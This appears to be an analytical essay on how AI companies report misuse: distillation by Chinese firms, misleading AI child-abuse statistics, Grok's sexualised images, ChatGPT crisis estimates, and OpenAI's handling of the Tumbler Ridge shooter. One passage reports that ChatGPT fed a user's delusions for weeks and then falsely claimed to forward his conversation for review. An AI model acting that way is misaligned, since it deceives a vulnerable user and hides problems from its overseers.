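OpenAI trains and runs its models in data centres, so it stands to lose if local opposition stops companies from building them. That opposition was growing when the report came out. Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn’t Create America’s Data-Center Revolt* (2026) cites a national survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in June and July 2026, up from 49% in March. Almost nobody read the posts, so they can't explain an increase that large.

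The report was still useful to people who wanted to blame opposition to data centres on China. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* observed that politicians who favoured data centres were already seizing on the idea of foreign interference, and predicted that such reports would fuel that idea regardless of their findings. Some headlines went well beyond the evidence. Hawkins (2026), in *Fake Chinese Accounts Are Reportedly Poisoning Americans' Stance On Data Centers*, attributed to OpenAI the claim that the accounts were affecting Americans' views, though OpenAI had said it did not find that effect.

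The same thing happened after X's announcement in August. Walker (2026) reported the 200 accounts under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, although the article's summary noted that opposition was already widespread. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reported that a Clemson University researcher then checked the accounts and found that most had no engagement. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has AI businesses that depend on data centres. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had already asked the FBI and White House advisers in June for a briefing on foreign propaganda against AI development and data centres (Walker, 2026).

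OpenAI can answer the charge that it smeared opponents of data centres well. It called the debate "legitimate", acknowledged that the operators were exploiting concerns people already had, and stated the campaign's lack of impact in its introduction. This gave journalists enough information to report the story accurately. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) did so, with a headline noting that the campaign "used facts that happen to be true". Suppressing the case because OpenAI had an interest in it would have been worse than publishing it.

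The facts in the report seem fair, but the presentation favours OpenAI. In June, OpenAI gave two small operations their own report, with a title about "AI debates in the US", whereas in February an operation that small would have been one case among seven. OpenAI also presented data centres as a national asset without mentioning its financial stake in them.

### How developers count distillation

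Developers routinely distil their own models, training a small model on a larger one's answers to make a cheaper version. They object when a competitor distils their models without permission, especially if the competitor extracts the step-by-step reasoning they normally hide from users.

Google's February 2026 edition discussed distillation before hacking by foreign governments. It described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and Google said it had recognised the attack in real time. Google called distillation a form of intellectual property theft, and *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* called it "a type of corporate espionage". Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called the theft label "somewhat loaded" and said Google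 had cast itself as both victim and hero. Google blamed researchers and private companies around the world and did not single out China.

Anthropic's numbers are far larger, and every company it named is Chinese. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic added newer counts in September.

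| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
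| MiniMax | 13 million | No total | |

The September totals can't be used to rank the companies because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's total averages about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot's about 250,000, so DeepSeek was the heavier user during the periods Anthropic counted. Anthropic also did not publish Claude's total traffic, which is needed to calculate what share of its business these exchanges made up.

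Volume also doesn't measure harm. Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges from Alibaba on its busiest day. The fake dating apps in the same Anthropic report sent fewer messages than that in two weeks, but they deceived tens of thousands of people.

### Who loses from distillation

Developers are the most obvious losers, because a competitor can get part of what they spent years developing for much less money. Google said the risk is "concentrated among model developers and service providers" and doesn't typically extend to average users. Anthropic did not estimate its losses, and some of the accounts will have earned it money. The US government says these campaigns included Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk.

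Anthropic also identified harm to other people. Services that resell access to Claude in China often open accounts with stolen payment cards or use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own users' requests to Claude, apparently without telling them, and Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude. The relayed material included names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. Anthropic did not say whether it had tried to notify these people.

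Distillation may also harm the wider public. Anthropic argued that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and said its own research found that such a model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges had little to do with either. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, found that Chinese institutions were using or proposing to use distilled models for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. Neither finding identifies anyone harmed by such a system.

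Anthropic has a policy interest in this argument as well as a commercial one. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and the rapid progress of Chinese models looks like evidence that those restrictions don't work. In its February post, Anthropic argued that this progress depended significantly on copying American models, and that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. Both points could be true, but they make the disclosure part of a case for a policy Anthropic already favoured.

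### The American advisory and the argument over a standard technique

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI backed the developers in a joint advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost was misleading because it left out the data obtained this way.

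The agencies claimed only that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly stressed that knowing about the campaigns is not the same as directing them. Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The agencies listed GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

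The agencies themselves described distillation as "a legitimate and useful technique", which is close to China's position. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as standard practice and said they were open to acting against real theft, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation is not illegal, and Chinese researchers have described it openly. In one 2024 paper, a team in Shanghai turned about 5,000 selected answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, data and model design.

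CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* pointed out that the American developers face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations who say the companies trained on their work illegally. This possible inconsistency doesn't excuse stolen cards or fake accounts, but it weakens the claim that learning from someone else's output without permission is plainly theft.

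The label can have serious consequences. In July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for distillation that amounts to intellectual property theft (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). The agencies also advised developers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. The Next Web warned that a customer whom a developer wrongly suspects would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

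### Whether distillation belongs beside fraud and surveillance

The case for including distillation in threat reports is that it often relies on fraud, breaks the developer's rules and may spread capabilities without safeguards. Other developers also need to know how to recognise it, and a company is still entitled to report a wrong when it is the victim.

Listing distillation beside fraud and surveillance suggests that they are the same kind of harm. Six of Anthropic's 42 cases in September are distillation, and all six are attributed to China. Without them, China's share of the cases with a named country falls from 15 of 33 to 9 of 27. The lower figure is a better measure of which countries' operators are hurting people. Distillation is better counted separately, as a commercial injury with possible effects on security.

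Grouping the cases this way can also hide people who were harmed. A user whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese military loaded surveillance footage of one person into what looked like Moonshot's model and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Anthropic listed the case as an example of a Moonshot customer's sensitive information being exposed, because Moonshot had secretly forwarded the request to Claude. That customer was conducting the surveillance, and Anthropic wrote nothing about what happened to the person on camera.

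## Child-abuse reports and a total that misled

Developers describe child abuse, like distillation, mostly in large totals. Unlike with distillation, US law requires them to report each case they know about. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, an online service that gains "actual knowledge" of apparent CSAM must report it to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible". The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement (approaching a child online for sexual purposes). It also raised the fines for companies that knowingly fail to report.

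The law does not require companies to search for abuse, so a company that searches harder will usually report more. Since the fines are for failing to report, a company that is unsure about an image has good reason to report it.

Companies rarely publish case studies of child abuse, partly because of how they find it. Software compares files with hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse images, and often nobody investigates what the user was trying to do. When somebody does, publishing the details could identify the child or warn the suspect. With its count for early 2025, OpenAI explained that it sends NCMEC extra information about the worst cases, including ongoing sexual abuse of children, so it evidently knows some cases well. Keeping those cases private is reasonable, but it leaves the public with only totals, and the best-known total of 2025 was badly misleading.

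### The "flood" of AI-made images

In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon filed 380,000 of the reports and OpenAI 75,000. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, filed fewer than 30. The Star also ran the article, as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025).

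Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* reports that the *Times* ran a correction a day later, explaining that the 485,000 reports included attempts to create AI-made material as well as the material itself. The correction didn't fix the problem, because most of the reports involved neither.

In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) gave a lower figure for the same six months, 440,419, without explaining the change. Amazon's and OpenAI's reports alone come to about 455,000, so NCMEC can't have included all of them. The figure for the first half of 2024 was 6,835. John Shehan, a senior vice-president at NCMEC, said the statistics released that day "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm".

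In January 2026, a Bloomberg investigation, also published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, found that Amazon's reports came from scanning data it had gathered to train its AI models. Amazon compared the data with a database of known abuse images and reported each match. An Amazon spokesperson said none of the reports involved AI-generated material.

Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon had provided almost no information about where the images came from. Without that information, NCMEC couldn't get them removed and the police couldn't look for an offender or a child in danger.

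Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, still cited the mistaken total of 440,419 reports in a letter to NCMEC on 2 March 2026. In the same letter, he welcomed a new law that would help to remove "these images".

### One checkbox for different events

The CyberTipline form has a single box labelled "Generative AI". Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explained that companies tick it for very different events. She and a colleague had learned this in 2025 by interviewing AI companies, other online services and NCMEC. A tick can mean that:

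- a user made a new abuse image with AI
- a user typed a request for one
- a user tried to upload a known abuse image to an AI service
- the company found a known abuse image in its training data

The people involved differ too. An image in training data may show a child who was abused many years ago, and its presence there doesn't mean that any user of the company's AI did something wrong. A newly made image may show a classmate whose photo was copied from social media.

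Under NCMEC's technical instructions, a tick means that the company believes the file's content is AI-generated, which was not true of Amazon's files. Companies can add an explanation in a free-text field, but a company filing hundreds of thousands of automated reports may not do so.

Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the reports in the July total (380,000 of 485,000) involved no AI-generated CSAM. She told NCMEC that it had known about the ambiguity for at least a year and needed to correct the public record and redesign the form. She argued that the error had misled lawmakers and made Amazon's AI products look unusually dangerous when the company was trying to keep abuse images out of its models.

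NCMEC replied that it had begun modernising its reporting systems, which would take several years and allow clearer reports. But companies decide almost entirely for themselves what to include, so even a perfect form could not make up for information they left out. Amazon's reports, for example, had included neither the file nor its hash.

NCMEC had enough information to doubt the total, though it is right that a form can't make an unwilling company provide details. Amazon filed these reports through a separate account, Amazon AI Services, whose volume had risen from an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000. NCMEC could have published its total with and without that account. Amazon could have prevented the confusion by explaining in a sentence or two what it was scanning.

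Amazon and NCMEC had plenty of opportunity to talk, since Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board. McNulty said her staff had told Amazon clearly that the reports were unusable. Yet NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned only a week earlier that many were probably false matches. Alarming totals can help a nonprofit that relies on government money and donations, but there is no sign that NCMEC misled anyone on purpose.

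### What the 1.5 million reports contained

NCMEC did not separate Amazon's reports from the rest until March 2026, in *The Work Never Stops*. Every figure in the table except Amazon's is a minimum.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies found in training data, excluding Amazon's reports | 12,000 |
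| Users making or holding AI-made CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to make CSAM by uploading images and typing prompts | 30,000 |
| Users altering or manipulating CSAM files with AI tools, without prompts | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming through chat | 3,000 |
| AI's role unknown | 133,000 |

Only about 7,000 of the 1.5 million reports, or about 0.5%, were clearly about users who had made or held AI-generated abuse material. Without Amazon's reports, the share is about 2%.

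The rows add up to roughly 1.43 million, 70,000 short of the total. By August 2026, NCMEC had revised its web page *Generative AI (GAI)* and raised the number of reports with an unknown AI role to more than 200,000, which nearly closes the gap. It had also dropped Amazon's reports and restated the 2025 total as "more than 400,000". NCMEC therefore doesn't know what role AI played in about half of the remaining reports.

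The 145,000 reports without prompts are also hard to interpret. NCMEC's web page says these users used AI to "engage or alter" a CSAM file, and engaging with a file might mean only uploading it. Yet NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made CSAM, the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000. If many of the 145,000 were plain uploads of existing images, the 182,000 overstates how often people used AI to make new ones. Those uploads would still be serious, because somebody abused a real child to make the original.

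McNulty had told Bloomberg in January that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". That description is hard to reconcile with a remainder of 400,000. Pfefferkorn relied partly on it in concluding that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume", so that conclusion was probably too optimistic.

Companies also miss much AI-made material. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had labelled only about 11,000 that way. The 158,000 files can far outnumber the 7,000 reports because they cover three years and one report can contain many files.

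None of these figures is a count of children. The closest is NCMEC's statement that investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. The number of victims must be higher, since investigators never identify many of the children in such images.

### Amazon's review

After Bloomberg's article, Amazon had people check what its software had flagged. Amazon (2026) told Grassley in April that 99.60% of its 1,098,047 detections were false positives, meaning the flagged files were not CSAM. It had confirmed 4,376 detections and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

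An error on this scale is possible because Amazon scanned billions of items and deliberately set its software to accept loose matches. If the software wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 of two billion harmless files, it would produce a million false reports.

The review also changed the meaning of January's correction. Bloomberg had reported that Amazon found a "high volume" of suspected abuse material in its training data, and Pfefferkorn had at first described all 380,000 reports as matches with known CSAM. But Amazon confirmed only 4,376 files for the whole year, so at least 375,000 of the reports must have been false. Most of the AI-related reports that NCMEC had publicised in September therefore showed no abused child.

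Amazon's other reports were far more useful. The company's child-safety page lists 26,500 reports of confirmed CSAM from all its businesses in 2025, most of them from its photo-storage service. The headline total combined these with more than a million false alarms, so anyone who saw only the total would have missed them.

Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before reporting them, and includes the web addresses where it found the images, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). The committee credited its own inquiry, which opened in April, but NCMEC had already noticed significant improvements from Amazon in the first months of 2026, so Bloomberg's article may deserve some of the credit.

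### More abuse, more users or more looking

OpenAI's counts have also risen steeply. It made 947 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2024, according to WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). It made 75,027 in the first half of 2025, 79 times as many, and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, a further rise of 69%.

A count like this is the product of several quantities:

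reports = users × incidents per user × share of incidents noticed × reports per incident

Suppose a company's users double and the share of incidents it notices rises from 1% to 40%. Its reports will increase 80-fold even if its users behave as before.

OpenAI told WIRED that it had expanded its capacity to review reports, that more of its products accepted image uploads, and that more people were using its products. User growth can't explain most of the first jump, because ChatGPT already had about 100 million weekly users in late 2023, and 79 times that is close to the world's population. Better detection and image uploads probably explain much more of it, though OpenAI hasn't published figures that would separate their effects. Uploads give people a new way to misuse the service, but they also give OpenAI something to match against known images.

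The rise from 2025 to 2026 is small enough that user growth could explain much of it. But OpenAI launched Sora, its video-generation app, in September 2025, so the 2026 count may include a kind of misuse that the earlier counts couldn't. Abuse per user may also have risen in either period.

The total also depends on how OpenAI files reports. It may file several about the same user or image, and it counts supplements to earlier reports. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI reported 126,226 pieces of content, almost exactly one per report, so one person who uploaded dozens of images could account for dozens of reports. Repetition is common across the whole reporting system, and NCMEC has received one child's images more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. OpenAI also reports requests and uploads as well as outputs, so its count doesn't show how often its models produced abusive material.

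Changes to Anthropic's transparency page show that its search methods have changed. An earlier version mentioned only matching uploads against known images. A later version added software that recognises previously unknown images, which accounted for about 13% of Anthropic's reports in the first half of 2026. The 2026 total is therefore higher than an earlier one partly because Anthropic had begun to search for previously unknown images as well.

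xAI, whose Grok model people used to make sexualised images of minors, filed many reports that were initially of little use to the police. It filed more than 135,000 in 2025, and NCMEC at first judged over 90% of them unusable because they contained so little information about users, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). xAI later resubmitted them all with more detail. It had filed another 127,000 reports in 2026 by the time it answered Grassley's letter of April that year (xAI, 2026). The totals alone don't show whether Grok's users were behaving worse or xAI was catching more of them.

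Ranking companies by these counts would be a mistake. Amazon had by far the most AI-related reports in 2025 and says it knows of no case in which its models generated CSAM. Stability AI had very few, but it can't see what people make with downloaded copies of its models. Shehan said in the original *Times* article that the companies with the most reports are typically more proactive about finding abuse.

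Companies can expect political trouble for reporting less child abuse, not only frightening headlines for reporting more. In April 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn questioned Google, Microsoft, Discord and X about a "puzzling and alarming decrease" in their reports (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Launches Inquiry with Tech Companies on Efforts to Protect Kids Online*, 2025).

Similar headlines appeared again in November 2026. Childlight, a child-safety research institute, compared the 4,700 AI-related reports of 2023 with the restated total for 2025 and calculated an increase of more than 8,400%, but also warned that reporting practices can make reports appear to surge. The headline of International Business Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) left out that warning. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked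 Reports in 2025* (2026) was more careful and explained that the total counts tips, many of which don't establish what AI had to do with the abuse.

Better evidence that AI-made abuse is growing comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit whose analysts examine the images themselves. They assessed 15,036 AI-generated images and videos as child sexual abuse in 2024 and 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its totals also depend on where its analysts look, but a company scanning its training data can't add a million to them.

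## Sexualised images, self-harm and violence that came to light elsewhere

The main figures on sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, also come from outsiders who examined the images. The Independent reported that on 29 December 2025, X, Elon Musk's social network, which has Grok built in, gave users a feature that could edit real photographs to undress people or put them in sexual positions. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on 14 January.

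### Three million images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, and The New York Times (2026) each published an estimate that month. heise online's *Analyses* compared the two.

| | CCDH | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 |
| Total it estimated from | 4.6 million over 11 days | More than 4 million over nine days |
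| Method | AI-assisted sorting | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand |
| Result | 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |

The *Times* and CCDH results are closer than they look, because the *Times* counted only women and interpreted its data cautiously, while CCDH's total includes men and children. CCDH's figure for women alone was almost two million.

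CCDH's sampling error is small. Its sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. For a random sample of that size, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.7 percentage points, which comes to roughly 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 images in the sample. On the same reasoning, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

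These margins cover only sampling error. If the AI tools overstated the sexualised share by five percentage points, the total would be about 230,000 too high. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* noted that CCDH also did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. Three million is therefore not a count of intimate-image abuse. It isn't a count of victims either, since users could make dozens of images of one woman.

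The total also leaves out images made in the separate Grok app, because CCDH sampled only images that Grok had posted publicly on X, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The app reportedly still undressed real people after X's January restrictions, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Outsiders can't draw a random sample of what people make there in private.

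Besides the limits already mentioned, X and xAI announced that they were blocking the feature in places where it was illegal and banning edits that put real people in revealing clothes. They don't appear to have published a count, although they were in a much better position to make one. They had the users' requests, the original photographs and any complaints, so they could have estimated how many different people users had targeted and how long the images stayed online. xAI's reports to the CyberTipline cover only children, so no routine count includes the women who appear in most of these images.

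Several countries responded by banning Grok, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The European Commission announced that an EU ban on "nudification" apps, which also covers AI-generated CSAM, began to apply on 2 December 2026. Officials and journalists could see the Grok abuse because it happened on a public feed. The sexual images in Microsoft's Storm-2139 case, by contrast, became public through a lawsuit over stolen access.

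### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI published its own figures on users in crisis, but users had alerted the company first. In March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody had before and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes these emails as one of the first signs of trouble.

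That May, ChatGPT spent weeks encouraging Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, it falsely told him that it was passing the conversation on for review. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of the exchange and found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. This suggests that the company could have looked for such cases without waiting for emails, although the analysis doesn't establish that OpenAI was running those tools on the conversation at the time.

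OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated how common the problem is, in percentages. The last column of the table applies those percentages to 800 million weekly users, the figure in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
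|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows can't be added together. Unlike the user figure, the message figure in the first row includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

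To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each condition, reviewed its definitions with outside experts and measured how often the signs appeared in real conversations. It warned that the signs are so rare that small differences in method can change the results considerably. A detection system misses some people in crisis and wrongly flags others, so

share flagged = (share in crisis × share of those detected) + (share not in crisis × false-alarm rate)

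If 0.10% of users are in crisis, and a system detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, it will flag 0.15% of users, and nearly half of those flags will be mistakes. A system that raised no false alarms but detected only half of the people in crisis would also flag 0.15% if 0.30% of users were in crisis. OpenAI explained this trade-off in a footnote but didn't give its detection or false-alarm rates, or say whether it had corrected the estimates for them.

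The people who showed signs of crisis were also not necessarily harmed by ChatGPT, and some may have found the conversation helpful. To estimate harm, readers would need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly, but for real conversations OpenAI gave only the improvement. It estimated that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, which could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one response a week, about 42,000 would still get a bad one each week at the 3.5% rate, and about 4,200 at the 0.35% rate.

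OpenAI did publish absolute scores from tests. The previous version of GPT-5 gave the response OpenAI wanted in only 27% of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, compared with 92% for the new version. On suicide and self-harm, the scores were 77% and 91%. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail them, so the scores don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

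OpenAI doesn't appear to have updated its estimates in the 13 months since, and it warned at the time that later figures might not be comparable. Its transparency page for the first half of 2026 has no count of users in crisis. In October 2026 it published its first report on teenagers' use. Teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used ChatGPT for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A low average doesn't rule out serious harm to a small number of teenagers.

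On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute, a unit of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which tested the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send parents. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after parents link an account, so most of the tests had probably ended too early. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, which relayed a Reuters report, Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI could help settle the dispute by publishing how many alerts it sends and how long they take.

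### Why a user in crisis doesn't fit a threat report

If OpenAI wrote up the Brooks case under its usual four headings, the victim would be listed as the "actor". The model's outputs, which in a scam case are evidence against the scammer, would be evidence against OpenAI. A ban would cut off a person who needed help and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

OpenAI also handles self-harm and violence differently. When users write about hurting themselves, it trains ChatGPT to acknowledge their feelings and steer them towards help. When they seem to be planning to hurt others, it sends the conversation to human reviewers, who can contact the police, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. Only the human review resembles the investigations behind threat reports. Anthropic could mention the distressed users of fake dating apps in its September report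 because a dishonest app studio was to blame.

Most of these cases therefore don't belong in a threat report. OpenAI's October 2025 post was a better example to follow because it treated the problem as a fault in the product. But OpenAI publishes threat reports regularly and seems to have published crisis estimates only once.

### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's reviewers do see threats to other people, and one account they examined belonged to someone who later carried out a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, DW reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were injured.

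OpenAI's abuse-detection systems had flagged her account in June 2025 for the "furtherance of violent activities". According to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, decided that the account didn't meet its threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and banned it.

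OpenAI's staff had debated the decision, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some wanted to contact the police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm campaigning on the case, so it has an interest in how people see the decision, but OpenAI confirms that it considered a referral.

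The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting. Provincial officials met with OpenAI the day after the attack, as previously arranged, and say the company did not mention the shooter's account. A day later, OpenAI asked them for an RCMP contact, SeekYourSounds reported. The public learned of the ban from the press about ten days after the killings.

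CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the attacker got around her ban by using a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

OpenAI published its February threat report about two weeks after the attack. It had taken months to prepare some of the report's cases, and rushing out a case study during a murder investigation would have been wrong. But none of the 31 cases OpenAI published up to October 2026 concerns a user who threatened people around them.

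### What changed in referrals to the police

In late February Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

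OpenAI explained its approach in April in *Our commitment to community safety*. Trained staff review automated flags in context, and people can appeal against bans. The company still requires an imminent and credible risk before it contacts the police, but it no longer requires the user to have specified a target, a method and a time. Harrison Dupré's *Too Little, Too Late* treated the post with scorn. Dropping that requirement does matter, though, because people planning violence don't always describe the whole plan to a chatbot.

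OpenAI first gave a number on 30 October 2026, when it wrote that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the figure had no baseline. OpenAI did not disclose how many referrals it had made in earlier quarters, which countries they went to or how many led to an arrest. Two hundred referrals among 800 million weekly users is about one for every four million people. Without earlier figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much its practice changed after Tumbler Ridge.

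OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases as evidence that referrals work. In one, police accused a farmer in Brazil of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

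If the 54 days were continuous, police arrested the farmer around 20 June, so his case can't be among the 200 referrals from July to September. It also isn't settled whether a plot existed.

The other case, about cyberstalking in Florida, may be the one 박 (2026) describes in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. In that report, a 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had told ChatGPT he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. This is much stronger evidence that a referral can protect someone, though one case can't show how often referrals do.

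OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, covering July to December 2026, is due in early 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). OpenAI says it will include anonymised examples of violence-related harm and "relevant data", but it has not committed to counts of referrals, bans or errors. If the report includes those counts, OpenAI will be reporting regularly on threatened individuals for the first time.

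Anthropic has disclosed less. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), the company reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks and has no published threshold for doing so. In one, a user in San Francisco had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive.

### Privacy and false alarms

OpenAI had a serious reason for its high threshold for referring users to the police. After the shooting, it argued that too many referrals can cause distress, for example when officers arrive unannounced at a young person's home. People also tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and may stop if they expect a visit from the police.

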